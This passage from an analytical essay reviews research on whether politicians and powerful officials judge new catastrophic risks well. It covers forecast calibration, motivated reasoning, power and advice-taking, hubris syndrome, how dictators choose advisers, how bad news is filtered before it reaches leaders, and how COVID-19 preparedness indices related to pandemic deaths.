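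Mandel and Barnes show how a reader could correct for analysts' underconfidence. If f is the analyst's probability, the corrected figure is fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ), and a = 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75% becomes 92%, while 50% stays at 50%. The correction cut the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. However, they chose a after seeing the outcomes, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own forecasting records. It would make the estimates of Friedman's officials less accurate, because they were already overconfident and the correction moves forecasts further from 50%.

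Excluding some forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and other forecasts used words such as "could" that were too vague to convert into numbers. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous cases with partial scores, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they instead counted the vague forecasts as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Their later paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words. It reports that these were also accurate but underconfident, and that easy topics did not seem to be the main reason for their accuracy.

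### Does formal procedure explain the difference?

Unlike Friedman's survey answers, the Canadian forecasts were reviewed. An analyst drafted each one, usually consulted other experts and officials, and then had to defend it to a manager, who had the final say. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made the analysts cautious. Their evidence is that the analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policy. Hard questions usually make people more overconfident, so something in the analysts' work probably had the opposite effect.

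But the two groups differed in more than procedure. The analysts were specialists writing about their own region, and most had postgraduate degrees. They also chose which forecasts to make, while Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked, on subjects from oil exports to British party politics. A Canadian specialist might have done just as badly on that survey. To isolate the effect of procedure, a researcher would have to give the same people similar questions with and without review by a manager, and nobody did that here.

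Evidence from the United States also suggests that formal procedure is not enough to ensure good judgement. Friedman describes Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements from National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' formal assessments, about the spread of nuclear weapons. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall. These samples are small, but they give reason to doubt that a report will be well calibrated just because it has been reviewed.

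Review procedures probably help when the reviewers want accuracy and know the subject. Even then, the benefit can be lost before it reaches the decision-maker. The Canadian analysts' numerical forecasts appeared only in internal drafts, and the reports sent to ministers and senior officials expressed the same forecasts in words.

### When politicians have to justify themselves

A Danish experiment suggests that accountability affects politicians differently from analysts, because an analyst's manager wants the forecast to be right, while a politician's audience may want something else. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020) compared 889 city councillors with 2,109 members of the public. Everyone saw a table of satisfied and dissatisfied users for two providers of care for the elderly and had to say which had performed better. The raw numbers were misleading,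 so participants had to compare the percentages, which were 83.0% for one provider and 74.7% for the other.

When the table labelled the providers A and B, people's politics made no difference to their answers. When it labelled one public and the other private, both politicians and citizens made more mistakes if the correct answer went against their views on privatisation. This is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to reach a conclusion they already favour.

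Christensen and Moynihan then told some participants that they would have to justify their answers. The researchers expected this to reduce the bias, as it had in earlier studies of the public. It did for citizens, but the politicians relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the figures. A separate experiment with 718 councillors found that having to justify their answers made them work harder on the information, and politicians seem to have put the extra effort into defending their position. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians have more reason than other people to be consistent, since voters and rivals punish them for changing their minds.

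The councillors knew that the figures were hypothetical, and only about a third of those invited took part. The dispute over privatisation was also decades old, whereas a new danger may not yet have divided the parties. A leader who hasn't taken a public position on it has nothing to defend. If the experiment is a good guide, experts should try to reach leaders before those leaders take a position, because demanding that they justify it publicly afterwards may harden a mistaken view.

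### Sunk costs, familiar policies and vivid stories

Other experiments have looked for errors that don't depend on party loyalty. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and people outside politics handled decision tasks. The politicians were more likely to put further resources into a failing course because of what had already been spent (the sunk-cost fallacy). They were also more attached to a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the same options were worded, and they weighed future benefits against present ones differently from other people.

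Two of these findings apply to dangerous technologies. A government that has spent billions on a weapon may keep developing it because of the money already spent, even when new evidence suggests stopping. A preference for the status quo may lead a politician to let a laboratory continue dangerous research, but it may also lead the same politician to keep an existing ban on that research. The experiments therefore don't imply that politicians will always take too little care.

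*In "A League of Their Own?"* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022) compared 211 elected local politicians with 260 students in the Netherlands to test whether political experience improves judgment. The study looked for errors that arise when people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture, or by how easily examples come to mind. It also tested whether people avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose.

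In one scenario, some participants estimated how likely their town was to make the headlines in every major newspaper the next year. Others estimated how likely it was to do so because of a terrorist attack on King's Day, a national holiday. Headlines about an attack can't be more likely than headlines for any reason, but an attack makes a better story, and a driver had attacked the royal family's procession on that holiday in 2009. In two of the three scenarios that tested for this type of error, the politicians rated the specific event as more likely than the broader one that included it. A government prone to this error might prepare for one vivid disaster and neglect the much larger group of disasters it belongs to.

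Vis and Stolwijk found that politicians and students mostly judged alike, and that political experience and expertise did not reduce the errors. Hafner-Burton and colleagues had warned that experience in one field doesn't automatically improve decisions in another, even a closely related one. Expertise may also have a drawback. In an experiment described in *The expertise paradox*, people who were given the impression that they were experts became more confident in themselves.

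### What do 162 comparisons show?

Single experiments can mislead, so Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, brought together 26 studies that each ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how much changing a feature of the question changed each group's answers. The two groups' reactions differed by a statistically significant amount in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after he adjusted for the differences that so many tests would produce by chance.

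*Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) found a weakness in this apparently strong evidence that elites think like everyone else. Most of the changes to the questions had no measurable effect on either group. When a change affects neither group, the two appear to react in the same way, but we learn little from this about how they think. Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 comparisons they considered unsuitable, merged similar ones, and then looked separately at the changes that did have an effect.

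| Comparisons included | Significant differences between elites and the public |
|---|---|
| All 162 in the original analysis | 19 (12%) |
| 90 after removals and mergers | 21 (23%) |
| 28 in which the treatment affected the public | 12 (43%) |
| 30 in which the treatment affected elites | 19 (63%) |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the gap. Many of the elite samples were small, so a treatment may pass the test partly because chance inflated its effect on elites, and that would also inflate the difference between the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz say the numbers are too small for strong conclusions. They also found that, without a treatment, elites and the public gave similar answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across questions.

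A difference in reactions doesn't show which group was right, either. In one study that Guntermann and Lenz single out, ordinary people expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought violence might help a candidate. The politicians seem to have misread the voters. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) report in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* that foreign-policy elites underestimated how much the public would respond to signals from international organisations, a related mistake they traced mainly to stereotypes about the public. A leader who makes this mistake might reject an international precaution as unpopular when voters would have accepted it.

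Politicians also appear to be no less self-serving than the people they represent. Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, found in five experiments that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

### From survey questions to catastrophes

Together, these experiments are evidence against the idea that holding office is a sign of unusually good judgement. Politicians may have more general ability than other people, as Swedish politicians do, but they make the same common errors and show some of them more strongly. The experiments are weaker evidence of how leaders would judge a catastrophe, because the tasks differ from that problem in two important ways.

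One limit of this evidence is that the participants were mostly dealing with familiar things. Danish councillors choose between providers of care for the elderly as part of their job, and the Canadian analysts had years of experience in their regions. Nobody has comparable experience of a novel catastrophic risk. If officials are overconfident about the size of NATO's budgets, which they could have looked up, they would probably also overestimate how much they know about an unfamiliar technology. But none of these experiments tested that inference, and a new subject might make some officials more cautious, because they would know how little they understood it.

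Catastrophes also usually have low probabilities, while the remedies for poor calibration suit probabilities near the middle of the scale. Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40% than to 10%. That works for his survey, where statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true about a third of the time, but it would be absurd to apply it to the chance of a nuclear war next week. The Canadian correction has the opposite drawback, because it lowers a forecast of 10% to 0.8%, and the simplified version that Mandel and Barnes designed for everyday use rounds this down to zero.

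The Canadian agency's scale could not express a small risk of catastrophe. Its lowest values were 0, 10% and 25%, so an analyst who believed a disaster had a 1% chance would have had to write either 0 or 10%. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a 1% chance justifies spending up to $1 billion to prevent it. A minister who took the analyst's figure literally would spend nothing if it was 0 and up to $10 billion if it was 10%.

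## Does holding power change how a person judges?

If politicians show some common errors more strongly than other people, it may be because people prone to those errors are more likely to become politicians, rather than because office changed them. Ambition and overconfidence do seem to go together. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records a successful 2026 replication in which people who wanted status more were also more overconfident. The relationship was modest, with standardised coefficients (similar to correlations) of 0.19 and 0.31 on two measures of the desire for status. To isolate the effect of power, researchers have to give it to people who didn't compete for it.

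### Power in the laboratory

Psychologists usually define power as control over resources that other people value, but many of their experiments create only the feeling of power. The most common method is the recall task, in which participants spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over somebody. Other experiments assign people to act as managers or subordinates, or expose them to words about power without drawing attention to the theme. Some studies ask people how powerful they feel. This again raises the problem of selection, because people who feel powerful may already have judged differently from others.

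Anderson and Galinsky (2006) used several of these methods in the five studies of *Power, optimism, and risk taking*. People who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and so were people whom the researchers had put in a powerful frame of mind. Those in a powerful frame of mind were also more willing to have unprotected sex, and negotiators who felt powerful took the risk of revealing more of their interests to the other side. Optimism about the risks, rather than belief in their own abilities, explained this behaviour. The participants were students, although a press release from Newswise applied the findings to heads of state. The effect weakened when the powerful person felt responsible, which is encouraging because a head of government has more reason than a student to feel responsible.

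*Power and overconfident decision making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments in which power led people to make overconfident decisions that lost them money. Three used the recall task, one measured people's power at work, and one assigned people to high-power and low-power roles. In the experiment on power at work, the link disappeared when people did not have their power in mind. Fast had earlier studied the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence a chance event. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008) reports that, after predicting the result of a die roll, everyone in his high-power group chose to roll the die themselves, compared with 58% of the low-power group, even though the odds were the same whoever rolled it.

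Optimism and confidence would matter little if leaders still listened to advice. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested whether power affects how people take advice. In one experiment, 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each contained. The researchers then randomly assigned them to write about having power, lacking it or what they had recently eaten. Everyone then saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own.

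The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The last column shows what the average weights would mean for someone who first guessed $20 and then saw an estimate of $30.

| Participants wrote about | Average weight on advice | Final answer in the example |
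|---|---|---|
| Lacking power | 0.28 | $22.80 |
| Recent meals | 0.26 | $22.60 |
| Having power | 0.19 | $21.90 |

Everyone gave too little weight to advice, and people who had written about having power gave it the least. They were also more confident, at 4.32 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.96 for those who wrote about meals, although their first guesses were no more accurate. Whether people had written about having power or lacking it explained about 5% of the variation in how much weight those two groups gave to advice, which is a small effect.

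The advice was always right, so ignoring it was bound to make answers less accurate. See and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 126 students estimated university tuition fees after seeing earlier students' real guesses, which were often wrong. The high-power group's final answers were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group. If power made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about nine times in 100, so the evidence that power reduced accuracy is weaker than the paper's title implies.

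The groups' different use of advice probably explains less than half of that gap. The high-power students would have cut their average error by $1,542 if they had always averaged their own guess with the adviser's. If they had only raised the weight they gave advice from 0.19 to the low-power group's 0.25, they would have cut it by perhaps $300 to $550. Chance differences in the students' first guesses may account for some of the rest.

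### Which findings have held up?

Methods that try to change behaviour by putting an idea into someone's head have a poor reputation. In the best-known example, the psychologist John Bargh reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words connected with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that independent studies, with plans registered in advance, have largely failed to reproduce such effects, and that the theory's supporters have mostly abandoned the research. Earlier, researchers who failed to get Bargh's result often published the failure as a finding about when the effect appears.

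In the recall task, unlike in Bargh's method, participants know that they are thinking about power. They may guess what the researcher expects and behave accordingly, which is known as a demand effect. For example, someone who has just written about being in charge may act as they think a boss would. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power* (2013), complained that much of the experimental work on power's harmful effects had this flaw, and that much of the fieldwork could not rule out that corrupt people seek power.

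In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) measured how much the flaw matters. They gave some of their 1,632 online participants the recall task and gave others a small amount of real power. In each group of seven, one person divided lottery tickets among five others while the seventh watched. The person in charge could not keep any tickets, and the instructions never mentioned power. More participants guessed the purpose of the study when they did the recall task, or when the researchers asked how powerful they felt before measuring their behaviour.

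Power slightly increased the risks that people said they would take, as Anderson and Galinsky's work would predict, but it had no significant effect on either of two measures in which participants' choices had real consequences. Dividing lottery tickets among strangers is very different from governing, so these results don't prove that holding office leaves people's willingness to take risks unchanged. But they do remove much of the experimental reason to think that holding office changes it.

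Other results have also weakened when retested. An earlier study reported that feeling powerful substantially improved people's golf putting and dart throwing. Calin-Jageman, a psychologist at Dominican University, and his colleagues retested this with golf and other tasks. Among 603 people, they found an average improvement in motor skill of 0.09 standard deviations, a result consistent with no effect. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated another experiment with 295 people instead of 113. It reproduced some of the effects on stereotyping but none of those on how readily people act.

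Galinsky and other defenders of the recall task replied with four experiments in which its effects weakened or reversed when people struggled to remember having power. This difficulty may explain some of the failed replications, and a president is unlikely to struggle to remember having power. But psychologists explained away the early failures of Bargh's experiment in a similar way. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers used it to predict, before collecting data, which replications would fail.

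Many experiments also can't show that having power is the cause, even when their results are real. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared high-power people only with low-power people. A difference between those groups could mean that power inflates confidence or that powerlessness lowers it. See's coin experiment avoids this problem because it included a comparison group who wrote about meals, but the tuition-fee experiment does not.

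The finding that power makes people more confident and less open to advice is the best supported of the three. See and colleagues measured how people used advice, and asked participants how powerful they felt only after the final answers, which made the purpose harder to guess. They also surveyed 208 incoming business students, most of them still working full-time, and asked their co-workers how open each was to advice. Students who reported more power were more confident, and their co-workers rated them slightly less open. However, the link with openness was reliable only after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as whether co-workers thought the person a good leader. These results justify a mild suspicion that power makes leaders listen less, but they don't show what happens to someone who holds real power for ten years.

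### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that years in office can do far more damage. They described "hubris syndrome", a disorder that leaders acquire through holding great power, especially after a run of success and with few constraints, and that usually fades once they leave office. Its 14 signs include contempt for advice, recklessness, and a belief that history or God will vindicate the leader. A diagnosis requires three signs, including at least one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome. They reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and concluded that George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair had developed it.

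Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and the public record, and did not examine the leaders as patients. Biographers know whether a leader's decisions succeeded. Chamberlain's certainty about Hitler and Bush's about Iraq look like symptoms because both policies failed, and the same certainty in a leader who turned out to be right would probably be seen as resolve. Baron and Hershey's subjects made the same mistake of judging decisions by their outcomes. Owen had also spent his career in politics alongside some of the people he was assessing.

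A better test would follow the same leader over time, using records made before anyone knew the outcome. Peter Garrard and colleagues attempted this in 2014 by studying how Thatcher, Blair and John Major answered questions in Parliament. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more as his premiership went on. This fits the theory, but three prime ministers is a very small sample, and a leader who has been in office for years also has more of their own decisions to defend. Nobody has established what causes the syndrome, so it is best treated as a description of how some leaders behave late in their careers.

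### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre adviser

Power can also damage a leader's judgement by changing who gives the advice, even if it doesn't change how the leader thinks. Egorov and Sonin model this mathematically in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the choice between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A vizier was a chief minister in some Muslim states, and in the model he stands for any close subordinate who could help overthrow the ruler.

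The argument is that a plotter needs inside help, so the vizier must sometimes decide whether to betray the dictator. A competent vizier is better at telling whether a plot will succeed, so he can stay loyal when the plotters are weak and change sides when they are strong. A mediocre vizier can't tell the difference, so betrayal is a gamble for him and he is more likely to stay loyal. The dictator foresees this and may choose the mediocre vizier, even though that vizier will govern worse.

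An invented example shows how the choice depends on the dictator's position. Suppose that half of all plots would succeed, and that joining a successful plot is worth 100 to the vizier while joining a failed one is worth nothing, because the dictator will kill him. A mediocre vizier who joins a plot can expect 50, so any salary above 50 keeps him loyal. A competent vizier judges plots correctly nine times in ten. When he thinks a plot will succeed, he can expect 90 from joining it, so the dictator must pay him more than 90. The dictator will pay the extra 40 for competence only if better government is worth more than that to him.

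| Situation | Salary to keep a mediocre vizier loyal | Salary to keep a competent vizier loyal | Extra cost of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of plots would succeed, failed plotters die | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| One plot in 100 would succeed, failed plotters die | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Half of plots would succeed, failed plotters keep something worth 40 | 70 | 94 | 24 |

The second row fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to choose less competent subordinates. The third row illustrates their explanation of why democracies tend to have more talented people in government. A democratic politician who fails to unseat the leader loses a job, but a dictator can't credibly promise to spare someone who has tried to remove him.

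In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) bases a later model on what subordinates could do if the dictator fell. A capable official has less reason to protect the dictator if the next ruler would gladly employ them.

These models are simplifications. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls his own a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is unsuited to precise forecasts. It applies best to generals and security chiefs, who can help a coup. A virologist or nuclear engineer has no troops, so a dictator can safely employ a very good one. The danger is that the expert's report will reach the dictator through someone chosen for loyalty.

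### How bad news gets lost

Subordinates may keep bad news from a boss because it reveals their own failure, contradicts something the boss has said in public, or could get them blamed for delivering it. Psychologists have documented a general reluctance to pass on unwelcome messages since the 1970s. The effect compounds in a large government. If a warning must go through five officials, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, the leader will hear it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

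Leaders who forget this will be too reassured when they hear no warning. Suppose a president thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and then hears no warning. If a real danger would always have produced a warning, the president can stop worrying. But if the warning had to pass through the five officials, the probability falls only to about 7%. Wei Dai's Blu-ray executives made a similar mistake when they trusted reassuring reports.

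The famine during China's Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people, shows how harmful the filtering can be. From 1958, local officials under pressure to meet impossible targets reported enormous grain harvests, and the state took grain from the villages as if the figures were true. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised his concerns with Mao Zedong in a private letter. Mao denounced him and removed him from his post, which showed other officials that they could be punished for speaking candidly.

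Democracies filter bad news too. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers gave figures as low as one in 100,000. The engineers were much closer, since two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster. Although nobody at NASA risked execution for reporting bad news, concerns about budgets, schedules and careers were enough to keep the two estimates apart.

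Elected leaders are probably less cut off from bad news than dictators, because newspapers, courts and opposition parties can bring it to their attention. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won more than nine in ten of the wars they started between the early nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, compared with about six in ten for dictatorships. They attributed this partly to open debate, which exposes bad plans, and partly to leaders' fear of losing elections. But democracies started few wars in that period, and those that did may have been richer or had stronger allies. Generals, journalists and voters also have some experience of war to draw on, whereas a free press can't report a new technological danger that almost nobody outside a secret programme or a specialist laboratory has noticed.

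### Experience, staff and organised disagreement

Holding office can also improve judgement. It brings a staff, access to almost any expert, and practice at questioning both. In a 2017 article, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argued that experienced presidents supervise their advisers better because they know which questions to ask and their advisers expect to be asked them. She contrasted George H. W. Bush, who had been vice-president and director of central intelligence before he fought Iraq in 1991, with his much less experienced son, who invaded Iraq in 2003. Two presidents are too few to establish the claim, and the wars had different aims. Practice at questioning people should still be useful when the danger is new, since a president can ask who disagrees and why without understanding virology.

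Some presidents have relied on procedure instead. In 1972 Alexander George, another political scientist, proposed "multiple advocacy", in which officials argue for competing policies in front of the president and a neutral manager ensures that each side has comparable information, staff and time. The debates among John F. Kennedy's advisers in October 1962 are the usual example of organised disagreement. Ford's show of hands in 1976 was nearly the opposite, since it made dissent embarrassing and nobody had the job of arguing for delay.

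Historians can examine multiple advocacy only case by case, but psychologists have tested similar procedures on small groups. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a strategy problem. In some groups, half the members had to attack the other half's plan (devil's advocacy). In others, half had to build a rival plan from opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). The remaining groups sought consensus. Both conflict methods produced better recommendations than consensus did. But the consensus groups were happier working together and more willing to accept their decisions, which may be why leaders so often prefer to run meetings by consensus.

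Later work qualified the result. Charles Schwenk combined the experiments in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply receiving an expert's plan, while the benefits of dialectical inquiry were less clear. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when someone really disagreed than when someone only played the part. A leader who appoints a devil's advocate but no one who actually doubts the policy may therefore benefit less than the experiments on students suggest.

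None of these groups included a person who could end the others' careers, and a president can ignore a well-argued objection just as easily as a student can ignore a stranger's guess about tuition fees. Friedman's two-minute warning about overconfidence might help, because it targets the confidence that seems to make powerful people discount advice. See and colleagues suggest that power might make less difference if people received advice before forming their own view, but they did not test this, since their participants always gave their own answer first.

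## Do rich and powerful states handle new dangers better?

Responding to a catastrophe involves the whole state, however well its leader takes advice. COVID-19 provides the best comparison between states, because almost every government faced the same new virus within a few months. If Sinick was right that power goes with rational leadership, the most powerful countries should have coped better than their wealth and state capacity alone would predict.

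The pandemic differed from a technological risk in ways that limit the comparison. No government could gain an advantage over a rival by letting the virus spread, so the pandemic offers little evidence about races to build a dangerous technology. The virus also came in waves, which gave governments several chances to correct mistakes. And the pandemic mostly tested how governments respond to a danger that has already arrived, while the hardest decisions about a technology, such as what rules to set for risky pathogen research, come before it has harmed anyone.

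### The index that ranked America first

The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, at about the time the virus began to circulate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The score also covers health care, compliance with international norms and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and government effectiveness. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

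Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six early studies in which countries with higher scores on the index did worse. One of them covered 167 countries in August 2020 and found a correlation of +0.41 between the score and deaths per person. Goldschmidt then followed 20 European countries for longer and found a negative correlation.

| Date | Correlation between index score and COVID-19 deaths per person |
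|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates of the 20 countries in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Their early success probably owed more to the virus reaching western Europe first than to anything their governments did. The later figures don't prove that preparation saved lives, because income per person predicted excess deaths across the 20 countries about as well as the index did (−0.71 compared with −0.69).

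### Adjusting for age and missing deaths

Early data had made well-prepared countries look worse than they were, because countries with good laboratories and registries count more of their COVID-19 deaths, and rich countries have more old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, instead of reported deaths. Their figures for 2020 and 2021 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington.

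They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if the virus had killed each age group at the American rate:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

For example, suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 20,000 excess deaths, and the reference death rate is 0.05% for people under 65 and 2% for older people.

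| | Younger country | Older country |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 9.5 million | 8 million |
| People aged 65 and over | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 14,750 | 44,000 |
| Actual excess deaths | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 1.36 | 0.45 |

The two countries have the same death rate, but the older one did three times as well once we allow for age.

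Before this adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was +0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have lower excess mortality. A straight-line relationship with the index accounts for about 15% of the variation in mortality, which is the square of the correlation. For government effectiveness, one small component of the index, the correlation was −0.60 and the share about 36%. Some items that seem much more closely related to pandemic preparation had almost no relationship with mortality, including emergency response operations (−0.03) and the epidemiology workforce (−0.11).

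The United States still did badly. According to the GHS Index website, 62 countries had lower mortality ratios than the United States, which the index had ranked first. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States came 41st. Ledesma and colleagues point to its poor score for risk environment, differing state policies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials.

The favourable result for the index also depends on who estimated the deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and *The Economist*, the link between the index and mortality disappeared. The estimates differ most for countries with low scores, where IHME's figures were generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three teams filled the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and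 colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* relied too heavily on official counts, and cite research in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the authorities had reported. The Zambian finding is a good reason to distrust official counts, but it doesn't show that IHME's model is right. Only the index's risk environment category predicted lower mortality with all three sets of estimates.

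The authors also had a stake in the answer. Five of the eight worked at NTI or Brown University, whose staff help produce the index, and two of them, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, wrote its 2021 report. They declared no competing interests, although they thanked the index team for its help. To their credit, they published the check even though their main result failed it.

### Why another team found no link

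*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covers 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, altitude, season and income, it found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either how many people caught the virus or what share of infections were fatal. Measures of health care also didn't help predict which countries did well. Two of those measures came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, where many of the researchers worked, so professional rivalry is unlikely to explain the result.

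Income per person accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in infections. Trust in government accounted for 7.4% and trust in other people for 16.5%, and countries with less corruption also had fewer infections. About 61% of the variation remained unexplained. Unlike Ledesma and colleagues, Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link with government effectiveness.

Both teams used IHME's data, so the disagreement must come mainly from what they did with it. One difference is which outcome they measured. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by the share of infections that are fatal. If better preparation cut each of these by 10%, deaths would fall by 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A study could detect the 19% fall in deaths but miss either of the 10% falls.

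The order of the calculations also affects the result. Ledesma and colleagues put income and the index into the same regression, while Bollyky and colleagues first removed the effect of income and then tested the indices on what was left. Since rich countries tend to be better prepared, removing the effect of income first also removes some of the effect of preparation. In the simplest case, where only one factor is removed, the estimated effect is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between that factor and the index. If r is 0.7, the second method's estimate is only 51% of the first's.

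This may explain why the indices did so poorly, but trust showed a clear association under the same procedure. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, there might have been 40% fewer infections, if the relationship is causal, which they stress their study can't establish. Some of the trust surveys date from 2020 and 2021, when a government's handling of the pandemic could already have affected the answers. Trust also differs from sound judgement, because it helps a government carry out its policy whether or not the policy is wise.

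### Islands and leadership

Geography explains some of the confusion. Many small island states have low index scores but could keep the virus out by closing their borders. The pattern is much clearer when 49 islands are analysed separately from 145 other jurisdictions. Outside the islands, higher scores went with lower age-adjusted excess mortality (a correlation of −0.53). Among the islands the correlation was −0.17, which could easily be chance, and average excess mortality was well under half that of other places. These figures come from the same research programme as IHME's earlier estimates, so they can't settle the dispute over how many people died.

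In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend the indices on different grounds. They argue that an index is meant to identify gaps, such as missing laboratories, and that filling these gaps is necessary but not sufficient for a good response. The indices don't adequately measure whether leaders will use the resources they have or whether the public will trust those leaders. They add that governments can hold one another to account for laboratories but not for the quality of their leaders.

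This is a fair defence of the indices as checklists. It also means that a high score is evidence of state capacity but very little evidence of good judgement. Stoto and colleagues find the strong result for risk environment reassuring. But Ledesma and colleagues tested each category separately, rather than controlling for the others as Stoto and colleagues report, so the result may partly reflect other strengths that well-governed countries tend to have.

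### Wealth, good government and power

A third study helps to separate wealth from the quality of government. *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries* (da Silva, Novaes and colleagues, 2023) used *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths and the World Bank's governance indicators, though missing data reduced the main analyses to between 131 and 143 countries. Income per person dropped out of the model because it added nothing useful once the researchers had allowed for factors such as age and obesity. Higher scores on a combined measure of government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption predicted lower mortality in all three periods.

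| Characteristic | Ledesma and colleagues: deaths | Bollyky and colleagues: infections | da Silva and colleagues: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Fewer deaths, but only with IHME's estimates | No link | Not tested |
| Income per person | Used only as a control | 4.2% of variation | Dropped from the model |
| Government effectiveness | Fewer deaths | No significant link | Fewer deaths, as part of a combined measure |
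| Military or diplomatic power | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

There is therefore better evidence that good government helps states handle new dangers than that wealth does, though not every study finds this. Da Silva and colleagues used governance scores from 2020, when some people may have rated their government highly because it was already handling the pandemic well. Government effectiveness also depends on both judgement and state capacity, and the data cannot separate the two.

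None of the three studies tested the effect of power, and the experience of the most powerful countries shows no obvious pattern. The United States, China and India are the top three countries in the Lowy Institute's power ranking. In 2022 the WHO estimated that excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 averaged about 140 per 100,000 people a year in the United States, 171 in India and close to zero in China. India's government disputed its figure. Russia, not far below them in the ranking, had about 367. A handful of countries is too few to show that power makes no difference, but these results don't support the idea that it brings better outcomes.

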